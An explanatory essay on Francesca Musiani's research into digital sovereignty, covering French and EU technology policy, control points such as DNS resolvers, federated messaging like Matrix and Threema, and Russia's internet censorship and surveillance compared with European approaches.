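# Francesca Musiani on digital sovereignty in French and European technology policy

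## Digital sovereignty in France and Musiani's part in the debate

Francesca Musiani is an Italian researcher at the CNRS, France's national research centre, who studies internet governance, or who sets the rules of the internet and how. Digital sovereignty is the claim that a state, a group of states or a community should control the digital systems it depends on. Musiani's best-known argument is that this control takes shape in the networks, protocols and services people build, as well as in laws and speeches. She turned the idea into a research agenda in 2022.

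Her training helps explain the emphasis. Musiani earned a doctorate in the socio-economics of innovation from the engineering school Mines ParisTech in 2012, with a thesis on decentralised internet services, in which users' machines share the work that a company's servers usually do. She joined the CNRS in 2014, according to the *CV de Francesca Musiani*, and founded its Centre for Internet and Society with Mélanie Dulong de Rosnay in 2019, according to CNRS Le Journal's profile *Francesca Musiani*. She now directs the centre, which has 16 CNRS staff. *Faculty Ambassador in France*, a profile from the International Association for Media and Communication Research (IAMCR), also lists her as a member since 2022 of the scientific council of ANSSI, the French state's cybersecurity agency.

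### What the term covers

People who call for digital sovereignty often want different things. Musiani starts from this point in *Reassessing "infrastructuring digital sovereignty"* (2025), where she calls the notion "polysemic" and notes that both authoritarian states and liberal democracies have adopted it.

The oldest use concerns state control. China made the claim early and Russia followed. Julien Nocetti, a researcher on the geopolitics of technology, explains in *Souveraineté numérique* (2023) that both governments have long thought of it as sovereignty over information, meaning what people publish on the web and the messages they exchange. Democracies make demands of this kind too. The Internet Society's *Explorer la souveraineté numérique et son impact sur l'Internet* (2022) gives the case of India, whose government told all service providers to keep information about their users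 for five years. (Musiani has been vice-president for research of the Internet Society's French chapter since 2017.)

In France the word more often refers to industry. In a 2022 interview for Souveraine Tech, *La question de la souveraineté numérique renvoie directement au point de savoir*, the law professor Florence G'sell tied the question directly to technological independence, meaning whether a country can make the chips, machines and software it needs, or at least choose who sells them. A state can have a great deal of control over content and still depend heavily on foreign technology. China spends heavily on semiconductors, yet in 2023 Nocetti described chips as still its largest import, ahead of oil and gas. Musiani points out that the United States, where officials and commentators often dismiss other countries' measures as "digital protectionism", has itself barred the Chinese supplier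 Huawei from its 5G market and subsidised domestic chip production.

Lawyers and EU officials tend to use "digital sovereignty" to mean legal authority, that is, whose law binds a company that operates across borders. The EU claims this authority in its data protection regulation of 2016, its later acts on digital services and digital markets, and its AI Act of 2024. Some scholars call this approach digital constitutionalism, the view that European digital law extends constitutional rights and limits on power to online services. Musiani uses the label but cautions that the approach often conflicts with what member states want for national security, and that the EU's industrial policy seems unable to produce companies on the American or Chinese scale.

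Users and communities also claim digital sovereignty, sometimes against their own governments. Musiani mentions Indigenous nations in America and Oceania, the province of Quebec, and civil society groups that want people to decide for themselves how their digital tools work. In 2022, a broad alliance of citizens in Brazil published a digital sovereignty charter. According to the Internet Society, the signatories deplored how large technology companies extract and manipulate local data, and urged the government to support open, interoperable technology and shared data centres.

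These aims can conflict. A rule like India's strengthens the state but gives users less control over their own records. So when a politician promises "digital sovereignty", it is still unclear who will gain power over whom.

### From Cold War computers to the arguments of the 2020s

French governments pursued the industrial version of digital sovereignty long before they had a name for it. In the 1960s and 1970s they tried to create a system of European computers to challenge American dominance, with the Soviet Union and the socialist countries of Eastern Europe as partners. Musiani draws on the historians Isabelle Gouarné and Olessia Kirtchik for this history and discusses it alongside the Minitel, a small terminal that French households used from the 1980s to consult directories and buy tickets over the telephone line. She treats the Minitel, the American military's research network and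 a planned Soviet network for running the economy as political projects in technical form. France also had Cyclades, Louis Pouzin's experimental computer network, which is the subject of an episode titled "France almost invented the Internet" in France Culture's podcast series *Une histoire de l'Internet* (2022).

Engineers from East and West cooperated on common technical standards throughout those decades, partly because the countries that lagged behind needed to catch up, so the period was not one of self-sufficiency. When the commercial internet arrived in the 1990s, the prevailing view was that information should flow freely and that governments would matter less and less.

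States came back into the discussion in the mid to late 2000s. Nocetti links their return to international debates "from Geneva to Tunis", the two cities that hosted the UN's summit on the information society.

The Snowden affair gave the idea of digital sovereignty real political weight. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively the United States was monitoring communications. The agency could collect data on an enormous scale because American companies ran so many of the world's services and so much of its infrastructure. For France, an industrial weakness was now also a civil liberties problem. Musiani singles out one response, a wave of data localisation rules, which require companies to store data inside a country or forbid them to send it abroad.

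In 2020 and 2021, a fact-finding mission of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, studied how to "build and promote" national and European digital sovereignty. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Julien Nocetti* (2021) comes from the mission's hearings. The mission's rapporteur, the deputy Philippe Latombe, wrote that sovereignty should guide political decisions for the next ten years. He recalled that sentence in the foreword to the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), and added that five years later France had not really made progress.

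Nocetti (2023) writes in *La souveraineté numérique, un instrument de politique étrangère* that in 2013 the debate still centred on who controls the internet. Ten years later, it also included artificial intelligence, 5G networks, quantum technology and the supply of components. According to Nocetti, the pandemic had exposed how much countries depended on one another for technology, and the war in Ukraine sped up the turn towards sovereignty.

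French and European opinion had by then split into two camps. Pessimists described Europe as a "colony" or a "vassal" that had more or less dropped out of digital history. Optimists pointed to its researchers, its software developers and the rising value of its technology companies. Nocetti thinks the pessimists are partly right, since European countries helped the big foreign platforms expand and moved their own production abroad. But he finds that their view focuses too much on the state, neglects individual self-determination and obscures how much every country now depends on others. He argues that Europe should aim to choose its dependencies, which seems a more realistic goal than ending them.

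### Protocols, resolvers and control points

Knowing a little about how technical systems work helps explain why a sociologist would look for sovereignty inside them. These systems, which Musiani called "plumbing" in the title of a 2012 article, "Caring About the Plumbing", are not hard to understand.

A protocol is a shared set of technical rules that lets separate systems communicate. For example, a customer of a French email provider can write to someone who uses Google's mail service because both companies' servers follow the same protocol, and neither company needs the other's permission. Engineers call this arrangement federation. Mastodon, a social network that European public administrations use, is also federated. When one company runs all of a platform's servers, it alone decides who may join and on what terms.

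A DNS resolver translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other. When someone types a website's name, their device sends it to a resolver, which returns the matching address, and the device then contacts the site. In most homes the internet provider runs the resolver, though a user can switch to another. Whoever operates it can see which names each customer requests. The operator can also refuse to answer or return a false address, so that the customer cannot reach the site in the ordinary way even though it is still online.

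A DNS resolver is a control point, a place in a network whose operator can allow, block or observe what others do. App stores are also control points, as is the equipment through which a provider routes its customers' traffic. Moving a control point into national or European hands changes which law applies to it, but its operator can still block or observe. Musiani reports that this is one reason DNS4EU, a European resolver initiative, has drawn criticism for concentrating too much in one place.

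### The contact-tracing app

These questions can come up in an ordinary public service, as they did with France's Covid app. In 2020 European governments wanted apps that would record when two phones had been near each other, so that people could later learn of contact with an infected person. Apple and Google, whose operating systems run on almost all smartphones, offered a common framework for building them. Most EU countries used it, and their apps could work with one another across borders, but France developed its own.

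Commentators have mostly attributed the French decision to digital sovereignty. Pizzul (2024), in *Digital sovereignty or sovereignism*, noted that few of them had tested this explanation against evidence. Pizzul selected 16 documents from French political bodies out of 438 on digital contact tracing and sorted their contents by theme. French politicians supported European interoperability at first, but it gradually faded from their debate. They regarded the involvement of Apple and Google in health care as highly problematic and largely preferred that national companies develop the app.

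Pizzul distinguishes digital sovereignty, which consists of practices, from "digital sovereignism", which consists of ideas, and concludes that sovereignist positions lay behind France's actions. Musiani also asks researchers to look at practices.

Sixteen documents from political bodies are good evidence of how politicians justified a national app, but weaker evidence of why France ended up with one, because engineers and health officials had their own reasons, which may not appear in political debate. France's independence was also only partial, since the state controlled the app but Apple and Google controlled the operating systems it ran on. France had also given up easy compatibility with its neighbours, which is a real drawback for a tool meant to follow a virus across borders.

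### Musiani's contributions to French public debate

Musiani came to this debate through network design and users' rights, the subjects of her early books in French, rather than through industrial policy. *La neutralité de l'internet* (2011), written with Valérie Schafer and Hervé Le Crosnier, is about the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. *Nains sans géants* ("Dwarfs without giants", 2013), based on her thesis, won a prize from the CNIL, France's data protection authority. *Internet et vie privée* (2016) is about privacy. The *CV de Francesca Musiani* also lists shorter French pieces, including a 2011 article in *ParisTech Review* on decentralised social networks as a way to stay connected and protected, and a 2012 article in *Droit & Société* on whether internet users need a charter of rights.

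In 2014 and 2015 Musiani sat on an Assemblée nationale commission on rights and freedoms in the digital age, made up of 13 deputies and 13 outside members. The Assemblée nationale's *Visioconférence avec les membres de la « commission numérique »* (2015) records a meeting on 26 March 2015 with Italian deputies and experts who were drafting a declaration of internet rights. Musiani asked how much their draft owed to earlier efforts, such as that of the Internet Rights and Principles Coalition. She also asked whether they were satisfied with their public consultation, since critics of similar exercises had questioned their length and how representative and diverse they were. Her questions were about who gets to write the rules, not about sovereignty. By then the commission had advised against blocking websites as a counter-terrorism measure, which is a position on control points, although nobody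 at the meeting used that term.

Sovereignty became prominent in Musiani's public work through her work on Russia. In 2019 she, Benjamin Loveluck, Françoise Daucé and Ksenia Ermoshina wrote an article for the French edition of The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. The English version, *Digital sovereignty*, examines whether the Russian internet can cut itself off from the rest of the world. In February 2022 Musiani appeared on the seventh episode of France Culture's podcast with Nocetti and the Russia specialist Kevin Limonier. The episode covers whether anyone is in charge of the internet, and the institutions and consortia that keep the network running.

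*Genèse d'un autoritarisme numérique*, a book for French readers on digital authoritarianism in Russia, came next. It covers repression and resistance on the Russian internet from 2012 to 2022. Its introduction (Daucé, Loveluck and Musiani, 2023) opens with 24 February 2022, when the invasion of Ukraine brought an immediate tightening of media censorship and internet blocking. In 2024 Musiani returned to the internet as a whole with *L'avenir d'Internet: unité ou fragmentation?*, written with Clément Perarnaud, Julien Rossi and Lucien Castex, on whether the network will stay unified or fragment. On 2 April 2026 the parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependencies heard her at a round table on digital infrastructure, according to the list of hearings in the Assemblée nationale's report.

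## Musiani's argument that sovereignty is made in technical systems

Musiani first made this argument in a conference paper, *Towards an Infrastructure-Based Sociology of Digital Sovereignty Practices* (2021), and developed it in a journal article, *Infrastructuring digital sovereignty* (2022). She starts from governments' usual view that states should reassert their authority over the internet to protect their citizens, institutions and businesses. Even this view requires more than alliances, treaties, military strength and trade, because a country also needs technology that local people own, control and operate.

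Most scholars who study digital sovereignty come from political science, international relations and international law. They treat it as a legal concept or as something politicians talk about, and Musiani thinks they have neglected the technical systems and the daily work that goes into them. For instance, a law can require citizens' data to stay in the country, but its effect depends partly on the people who build the data centre, decide where the backups go and keep the machines running.

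Her complaint was fairer in 2022 than it is now. *Digital sovereignty – Rhetoric and reality* (Falkner, Heidebrecht and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of studies comparing rhetoric with policy in nine areas of EU digital policymaking, and reported a move towards more control in all of them. So political scientists also look beyond speeches, although they mostly study policy rather than technical systems.

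Musiani uses the term "infrastructuring" for the work of building, running, altering and contesting technical systems, through which sovereignty takes practical form. She uses a verb because the work never ends. In the slides for a talk in Vienna in June 2022, *Can digital sovereignty be infrastructured?*, she applied the same idea to institutions. She argued that researchers should not assume that a state has a fixed identity before it starts using networks to exert authority, because using them this way can change both the institution and the territory it governs.

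The slides give researchers two tasks. The first is to follow the projects in which someone promises sovereignty, tries to build it or co-opts it for another purpose. The second is to examine the technical components closely to find out what view of sovereignty people have built into them. With a national DNS resolver, researchers would study the ministries and companies behind the project for the first task, and its list of blocked sites, its logs and the rules on who may change them for the second.

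### Infrastructure as a mediator

The hardest part of the argument is Musiani's claim that infrastructure can be a "mediator" as well as a tool. The word comes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Unlike a tool, which carries out what its user wants, a mediator changes the result. A technical system can therefore change a political decision while carrying it out, though this does not mean that machines have intentions.

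Musiani combines this with two other borrowed ideas, the control point and "inscription". The control point comes from the internet governance scholar Laura DeNardis, who later wrote *Geopolitics at the Internet's Core* (2025) with Musiani, F. Alexander and N. Levinson. Inscription is the sociologist Madeleine Akrich's term for the way designers write their assumptions about people into a device. Samuele Fratini, a researcher on secure messaging, traces the history of both ideas in *Governing (Socio)Materialities at the Intersection of STS and Internet Governance* (2025). He argues that internet researchers adopted them out of necessity, because by the end of the 2000s governments were increasingly working through private companies, for example to seize domain names, and scholars who watched only the official international bodies could not explain this.

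A study from a panel that Musiani and Ermoshina organised in 2024 helps test the idea. Researchers measured how internet networks in several EU countries had blocked websites to carry out the EU's sanctions against Russian entities. They found that the blocking varied from place to place and that users generally got no explanation or chance to appeal. A sceptic could call this poor enforcement, a problem lawyers have long known about, and see no need for a new word.

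The other study is better evidence for Musiani's argument. It examined the French and Swiss Covid contact-tracing apps around Lake Geneva, where people's daily lives cross the border. The two countries disagreed about who should control the technology and what roles the state, Apple and Google should play, and they ended up with entirely incompatible systems. As a result, digital tracing stopped at the border, which neither government seems to have intended.

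### The 2025 reassessment and two research projects

The 2022 article was mainly about states. In her reassessment three years later, Musiani gives more room to people who think control should rest with users and civil society, and who build federated services for that purpose. She also asks researchers to study how governments draft industrial policies and adapt them to circumstances, alongside the technical systems. She hypothesizes that rival states imitate one another's digital models as well as competing with one another.

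The piece reports little new fieldwork. Its examples, such as the European cloud project Gaia-X and the DNS4EU resolver, are mostly possible sites for fieldwork. Musiani says two projects, both co-led by her research centre, now let her test the 2022 agenda.

| | DIGISOV | ClaimSov |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2024–2027 | 2025–2028 |
| Places compared | Europe, China and Russia | The EU, with France and Germany; the United States and Canada; Russia and China |
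| Methods | Legal and political sociology, STS, discourse analysis | STS, communication studies, digital governance studies |
| Main question | How do digital rules and models develop, and how do they travel between states? | How do claims to digital sovereignty compare with policy and practice? |

France's national research agency, the ANR, funds DIGISOV and the French part of ClaimSov. It is contributing 422,021 euros to ClaimSov over 36 months from March 2025, according to its project record, *(Re-)claiming digital sovereignty in discourse, policy and practice*. The partners are Musiani's centre, the Université de Montréal and the WZB, a social science institute in Berlin.

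ClaimSov's leaders have studied digital sovereignty in different ways. Julia Pohle, who leads the German side, is known for analysing it as political language. Stéphane Couture leads the Canadian side. In a published dialogue, *Sovereign AI, the fragmented internet, data crawlers, and the opacity of consent forms* (Couture, Toupin and Borbach, 2025), he said that one aim was to understand the difference between what people say about digital sovereignty and how they enact it, but that the team was "only just starting". Neither project seems to have published comparative results by late 2026, so the agenda still rests mostly on separate case studies.

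### Government messaging on Matrix

One of those cases is the chat protocol Matrix. An organisation that adopts Matrix runs its own server, or pays a supplier to run one, and its staff have accounts there. Matrix is federated, like email, so staff in different ministries can write to one another across servers. In a group conversation, every server with a member in the group keeps a copy of the history. With end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices can read the messages, although the servers still handle information about who is talking to whom.

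WhatsApp and Signal are centralised, with a single organisation controlling each service. Peer-to-peer tools are at the other extreme, connecting users' devices directly to one another. Ermoshina and Musiani describe federation as a middle way in their book *Concealing for Freedom*. Supporters of federation recognise the dangers of centralised services but consider peer-to-peer tools harder to learn.

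In *The Politics of Federated Protocols* (2026), Musiani examines European governments' adoption of this compromise. Drawing on continuing fieldwork among developers and at policy events, she argues that governments are using federation to reduce their dependence on American services. France has Tchap, a messaging service for public servants. Element, a company founded by the team behind Matrix, lists Tchap as a Matrix deployment in *The importance of open standard federation for chat*. Element sells Matrix products and so has an interest in reporting wide adoption; it says in *Digital sovereignty is built on an open standard that enables federation* that more than 25 governments have deployed Matrix-based systems.

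Musiani's colleague Ksenia Ermoshina has been doing ethnographic research on how European public institutions deploy and adopt Matrix. In *A federated sovereignty*, Ermoshina (2025) reports that the political crisis in the United States is eroding trust in WhatsApp, and even in Signal, however strong their encryption is. That makes sense, because encryption can keep a foreign company from reading a minister's messages but can't stop it from changing its terms or closing the account.

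A government could escape that risk by building everything itself, at great expense. Protocolized's *A Government Guide to Open Protocols* presents open protocols as a middle path between building everything and relying on vendors such as Microsoft or Oracle, because institutions can still change suppliers. In principle, a ministry using Matrix can take the app from one supplier and the server from another, and replace either later.

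Activists and journalists turned to federated messaging for different reasons than states did. Ermoshina and Musiani tracked post-Soviet activists and journalists as they moved from the Russian social network VK to Facebook in 2011–2012, and from Facebook to Telegram in 2016–2018. Some then turned to Matrix and other decentralised tools amid controversy over whether Telegram was collaborating with the Russian government. In the title of their 2021 article *Messageries fédérées*, the two researchers asked whether federated messaging was a form of "digital resistance" through architecture. In 2026, Musiani was writing about states adopting it.

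She finds that the two sets of users want conflicting things. Tools for people at high risk often emphasise anonymity, because an activist may be in danger if anyone can connect an account to a legal name. An administration wants to verify its users, because a civil servant who receives an instruction needs to know who sent it. Disappearing messages protect a journalist whose phone the police seize, but an administration needs an archive in case it has to show a court or an auditor how it reached a decision. Activists also want to minimise metadata, the record of who wrote to whom and when, which officials may need for accountability.

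A better app can't resolve all of this, because an official service needs systems for verifying staff and keeping records. Whoever runs them may be able to exclude users or read old conversations. By Musiani's reasoning, a government that leaves WhatsApp for Matrix therefore replaces a foreign control point with new domestic ones. This may be an improvement for the state, but its employees could reasonably see it differently.

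The essay *Jabber/XMPP*, which supports XMPP, an older rival to Matrix, argues that governments are confusing open-source code with an open standard. It says Element keeps tight control over changes to Matrix, and that Element's current and former employees hold most of the key leadership positions in the Matrix Foundation. XMPP's supporters have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, changing suppliers would give governments less independence than it appears to. Maintenance also costs money. The introduction to an interview by Gates and Martin for NGI Commons, a project on digital commons, mentions the Matrix team's "frank discussions" about financial sustainability. A state that runs its own server can still depend on a foundation that struggles to pay its developers.

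### Threema, a closed service that supports state sovereignty

Threema, a Swiss secure-messaging app, suggests that digital sovereignty does not require open, federated technology like Matrix. Threema is a private service that is deliberately not interoperable with other messaging systems, yet Fratini found that it had come to support the sovereignty of the Swiss state.

For *The Sociotechnical Politics of Digital Sovereignty*, Fratini (2025) interviewed Threema staff and people in Swiss institutions and analysed corporate and institutional documents. Fratini looks for "frictions", tensions that reveal how an arrangement works, and finds three. The first concerns privacy, since Threema limits metadata and surveillance. The second is the refusal to interoperate, which Fratini calls seclusion. The third is territorial and concerns Threema's place in Swiss institutions and the location of its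 servers. These features, together with contracts that specify where servers must be and a public image built on trust and Swissness, reduced dependence on foreign services.

Users contribute to this as well. In *Data localization as contested and narrated security*, Fratini and Musiani (2024) analysed 17 interviews with Swiss users of Threema and found that the users often invoked national borders as a symbol of security and reliability. They wanted control over their own data and looked to Swiss jurisdiction to strengthen it, so their demand for personal privacy ended up supporting a territorial idea of sovereignty.

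Threema is good evidence for Musiani's advice to study practice, because its design alone would have been a poor guide to the political result. But it is one company in one small, rich country, and its staff have commercial reasons to stress how Swiss it is. A lawyer might also object that Swiss jurisdiction explains most of the result. Fratini answers that sovereignty takes effect through procurement rules, certification and developers' everyday decisions, and the contract clauses on server location support this.

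The comparison with Matrix also shows that "less foreign dependence" can mean different things. Matrix is supposed to let a government change suppliers, whereas a government that adopts Threema exchanges a foreign supplier for a domestic one and would have trouble moving its conversations elsewhere if the company raised its prices or closed.

### Does the definition exclude anything?

Musiani uses "infrastructure" broadly. Her examples in the Vienna talk, as summarized by the Austrian engineering association OVE, range from submarine cables to Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. In *Circumventing the "Sovereignization" of the Russian Internet* (2024), she and eight co-authors define infrastructure by its function, so anything that helps to structure, enable or constrain how people live together online can count, including applications and software.

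This has an advantage, because a researcher who studied only cables and data centres would miss Tchap. But the definition excludes very little that exists online, since "building, running, altering and contesting" covers most of what people do with technology. If every software update makes sovereignty, there is little point in saying that a particular one does. Fratini also sees this difficulty. He writes that scholars open "Pandora's box" once they accept that everyone who shapes the internet helps govern it.

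Musiani first instructs researchers to look at projects where somebody promises or intends sovereignty, which rules out an ordinary update. This limit could also exclude some of the best cases. Fratini describes Threema's contribution to state sovereignty as unexpected, so a researcher who looked only for declared sovereignty projects might never have studied it.

Couture and Toupin's work raises the same problem in a more extreme form. Toupin studied an encrypted network that South African opponents of apartheid built in the 1980s and 1990s. Activists typed a message on a smuggled computer, encrypted it, turned the data into sound and recorded it on a cassette, which they played down a public telephone line to London. Toupin argues that the term "digital sovereignty" fits because the activists could repurpose and govern the tools they needed, even though nobody used the term for the network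 at the time and it depended on other people's telephone systems.

A narrower test would be whether a change in a system alters who can allow, block or observe what others do, or who can leave. The apartheid-era network passes because it stopped the police from reading the activists' messages, and Tchap and Threema also pass. An American cloud service relabelled "sovereign" but otherwise unchanged would fail, as would a minister's speech that leads to no such change. The test is an inference from Musiani's interest in control points. It would leave her less to study but make her claim easier to prove wrong.

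### Who ought to have control

Pohle and Thiel start from the speeches that Musiani wants to look beyond. In *Digital sovereignty* (2020), they sort claims by whether they concern the self-determination of states, companies or individuals. They find that these claims usually express aspirations or recommendations and seldom describe existing practices. They conclude that sovereignty in digital policy is now less a legal or organisational concept than a "discursive practice", a way of speaking that people use to achieve political ends.

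Couture and Toupin's position is closer to Musiani's. In 2019 they wrote about the term's many meanings, and they now call it a "boundary object", a concept that different groups can share while each uses it in its own way. Couture adds that people perform and construct sovereignty, and that it is partly a matter of design, including how a cloud service asks its customers where to store their data.

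These accounts complement each other more than they conflict. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for internet research, warns in *Digital Sovereignty* that politicians can use the term to dignify almost any policy without promising anything verifiable. Fieldwork like Ermoshina's and Fratini's can provide some verification by finding out who runs a service and what the contracts contain. But researchers still need to study the language to know what anyone promised or why voters wanted it.

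Neither approach settles who should be in charge. A government can build an efficient censorship system or an efficient messaging service for its officials, and both count as successful infrastructuring. Preferring one requires a principle from outside these approaches. Pohle and Thiel point to one when they describe democratic sovereignty as including citizens' right to self-determination. Fratini's doctoral thesis, *Geo-infrastructures of Sovereignty* (2026), concludes that lasting democratic forms of digital sovereignty require attention to the work that makes infrastructures "legible and governable". This standard is sensible, but it depends on a commitment to democracy, and a government that wanted to keep its filtering secret would have no reason to accept it.

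The principle may not be enough either, because citizens' legitimate interest in an archive of what their officials decided can conflict with the officials' legitimate interest in some privacy. Fieldwork on a service like Tchap could establish who can open an old conversation. Legislators and courts should decide whether those people ought to have that access, and the fieldwork would inform their decision.

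## Russia, China and Europe compared

Russia was the pilot case for Musiani's research agenda, and it helps researchers judge whether European digital sovereignty is fundamentally different from the authoritarian version. China filtered its internet from the start, but the Russian part of the internet, known as the RuNet, developed fairly freely, and the share of Russians online rose from 15% in 2005 to almost 60% in 2011. The state then had to take over a working network piece by piece, so researchers could see which methods it used and which of them democracies also use.

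### How the Russian state took control

Daucé, Loveluck and Musiani (2025), in *Digital Authoritarianism in the Making*, the revised English edition of *Genèse d'un autoritarisme numérique*, date Russia's turn to digital authoritarianism to the winter of 2011–2012. Protesters had used social media to organise against electoral fraud, and Vladimir Putin was about to return to the presidency. A law of July 2012 created a national blacklist of websites, at first covering material such as child pornography and encouragement to suicide. In December 2013 a second law allowed sites that called for unauthorised protests to be blocked without a court ruling.

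Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, keeps the blacklist. It issued 49 warnings to media outlets in 2008, the year the government set it up, and by 2020 it had blocked several hundred thousand websites. Internet providers carry out the blocking and must also help the security services with surveillance.

Russia's surveillance system, SORM, began with telephone tapping in 1995 and reached the internet in 1998. Providers store the content and metadata of their customers' traffic, and officers of the FSB, the domestic security service, can retrieve both without a warrant from a terminal in their own office. Under rules revised in 2018, providers must keep the content of calls and messages for 30 days and the metadata for three years.

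Separate filtering equipment stops customers from reaching blacklisted sites, and since December 2016 a device named Revizor has automatically checked whether each provider complies. Providers soon noticed that *Revizor* is also the Russian title of Gogol's *The Government Inspector*, a play about corrupt officials.

The sovereign internet law of 2019 went further by requiring major operators to install equipment, at the state's expense, that can identify a particular service's traffic and block or slow it. Roskomnadzor can also direct how traffic travels between networks. In March 2021 it used the new equipment to slow Twitter. Musiani and her colleagues call this governance by infrastructure, the use of technical systems such as traffic routing or filtering for political ends.

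The state can shape what people read without blocking anything. A 2016 law made Yandex, Russia's leading search company, liable for the stories in its news service unless they came from outlets registered with Roskomnadzor. Bronnikova and colleagues report that a 2020 audit found that 14 large outlets dominated the service.

### Providers, activists and "parallel" RuNets

In *A market of black boxes* (2021), Ermoshina, Loveluck and Musiani studied how providers coped with these demands between 2017 and 2019. They interviewed 15 people, including providers, lawyers, equipment sellers and anti-censorship activists. They also followed providers' online forums and read the sellers' documents.

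They found that the state had much less control than the laws suggest. It was slow to certify surveillance equipment, so providers had to guess what would satisfy it. By one estimate, SORM was missing or badly configured at 70% of providers. In 2017 the authorities brought 451 cases over SORM and fined 196 operators, but a fine of $400 to $660 was often cheaper than the equipment. Some providers shared the cost of the equipment, and others blocked less than the law required. Sellers advertised ways to avoid penalties. The director of an association of small providers said that providers who had taken the surveillance devices apart put the sellers' gross margin at about 90%. The association was preparing a complaint to the competition authority.

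Going to court helped less. OrderCom, a consultancy that supports providers against Roskomnadzor, reported that 15% of decisions were overturned in 2016. But the researcher Serguey Hovyadinov counted only 46 successful challenges to 33,533 court decisions between 2012 and 2017.

The interviews probably overstate resistance somewhat because of how Ermoshina and her co-authors found participants. They first approached experts they had met at events such as the Internet Freedom Festival, then asked them to recommend providers, most of which were small or medium-sized. Large companies, which were buying up the small ones, had to meet the surveillance requirements in full.

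The study contributed to ResisTIC, a French-funded project from 2018 to 2022 on how Russians adapted to and resisted online controls. Its team conducted nearly 100 interviews with people such as journalists, publishers, lawyers and activists, and observed meetings and online communities. The researchers took digital security training because a careless message could endanger the people they interviewed.

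Their clearest example of failed control is the attempt to ban Telegram. Roskomnadzor ordered the block in April 2018, after the messaging service refused to give the FSB its decryption keys. It then blocked some eighteen million internet addresses, many of them belonging to Amazon and Google, and cut off small businesses unconnected to Telegram. Telegram's Russian audience still doubled, and government bodies kept their own channels on it. The authorities lifted the ban in June 2020.

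In her 2021 conference paper, Musiani concluded that a project of central control had paradoxically left room for everyday resistance and for "parallel" RuNets where some freedom of information survived. For example, unofficial online libraries kept moving and copying their collections, and the news site Meduza reached Russian readers from Latvia.

Many Russian activists also trusted Google, because it refused most of the Russian authorities' requests for data. French politicians treat dependence on Google as a loss of sovereignty, but it could protect these activists. Using Google also meant giving their data to an American company, which Bronnikova and colleagues regard as a paradox.

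Many people used circumvention to get films or books without paying rather than to express opposition, and most of those with the skills told researchers that they "don't do politics". Daucé and colleagues even wonder whether circumvention tools make censorship easier to accept.

### What changed after February 2022

Within weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian government had blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. A new law on "false information" about the army allowed prison sentences of up to fifteen years. The human rights group OVD-Info counted 20,056 people detained for expressing antiwar views between the invasion and August 2024. That summer Roskomnadzor ordered Signal blocked and YouTube slowed. In occupied parts of Ukraine, Russia took control of internet providers and routed their data to its own territory.

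Daucé and colleagues, whose account runs to September 2024, describe all this as a change of scale rather than nature, since the state tightened mechanisms it already had. That seems right about the equipment, but access to justice changed more fundamentally. Until 2022, Russians who had lost in domestic courts could go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which in June 2020 found in several judgments that Russia's system for taking down content was incompatible with the European Convention. Russia left the Strasbourg system in March 2022, and under a law passed that June it would not enforce later judgments.

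Providers may also have less freedom now to decide how they filter. Ermoshina and her co-authors did their fieldwork before the 2019 law brought in the new equipment, when providers still chose and ran much of their own filtering. Researchers can no longer travel to Russia to check. Many activists and independent journalists have left and now try to reach readers at home from cities such as Riga, Berlin and Tbilisi.

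Maksut Shadayev, Russia's digital minister, said in 2022 that the country had achieved digital sovereignty because most foreign companies had left. "Now, we are alone," he added. Valéry Kossov, who wrote the book's chapter on law, thinks technological sovereignty is still far off, partly because the war has disrupted trade with the West.

### The case for a difference in kind

Supporters of digital constitutionalism would say that a European rule differs from a Russian one even when both use the same technique. In Europe, people have rights against whoever applies the rule, including the state, and can ask an independent court to enforce them. Voters can also remove the government that made the rule.

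The EU once had a data retention law that made telecoms companies keep records of who contacted whom, though not what they said. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged it, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy. Russia's rules on stored traffic go further, since they cover content. No court struck them down, though providers' complaints about cost helped to soften them.

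The Russian government has also used its control of the internet to weaken the opposition in elections. Before the 2021 parliamentary vote, opposition leader Alexei Navalny's movement offered an app that showed voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party. The authorities threatened staff at Apple and Google with prosecution until the companies removed it. A European government that misuses a filter still has to face an opposition that can campaign online.

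Russia, China and Europe also differ in their aims. In her 2025 article, Musiani cites the political scientist Daniëlle Flonk for the view that Russia and China promote "illiberal" norms of content control, and the lawyer Giovanni De Gregorio on European digital constitutionalism. Russia and China have jointly promoted "internet sovereignty" as an alternative to American dominance, with companies such as Yandex and Tencent as national champions. China has also become much more active in international internet bodies since the 2010s and promoted its digital norms in other countries. ResisTIC did no comparable fieldwork in China, so the comparison with China relies on other scholars' work.

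This argument is a strong case against treating the regimes as equivalent, but it is weaker as a defence of any particular European measure, because a right to appeal protects people only if they know about the order and can afford to challenge it.

### What regimes borrow from one another

Musiani accepts that these models differ but argues that the boundaries between them are permeable. She says that some features of the Russian and Chinese models are spreading to democracies, including in Europe, and that Western companies have helped to build authoritarian systems, but the evidence she cites is uneven.

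Her claim about Western companies is the best supported. She cites an investigative book by the journalist Olivier Tesquet, and Daucé and colleagues use the same book in their French edition to name two French firms, Amesys and Nexa, that supplied Egypt and Libya. Russia's filtering also depended on Western suppliers. Bronnikova and colleagues write that losing software from firms such as Sandvine and Nokia after the invasion badly affected Russian monitoring and blocking, but they give no source.

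Musiani writes that democratic governments are "interested" in facial recognition and credit scoring, but she does not claim that they have adopted such systems. She cites three works for this, including Félix Tréguer's study of surveillance during the pandemic. She also cites research on a more benign convergence between China and the EU, on action against monopolies.

Musiani's most striking claim, for which she gives no citation, is that rivals imitate each other's oppressive practices and use the opponent's behaviour as the excuse. Daucé and colleagues make a similar argument about the blocking of Russian content in the West, which they think undermines the principles Western authorities say they are defending. The clearest case of copying in their book is Georgia's 2024 law on foreign influence, which was inspired by Russia's law on "foreign agents" and adopted despite mass demonstrations.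 This is evidence that a neighbour Moscow wants to influence imitated Russia, but it doesn't show that France or Germany learned anything from Russia.

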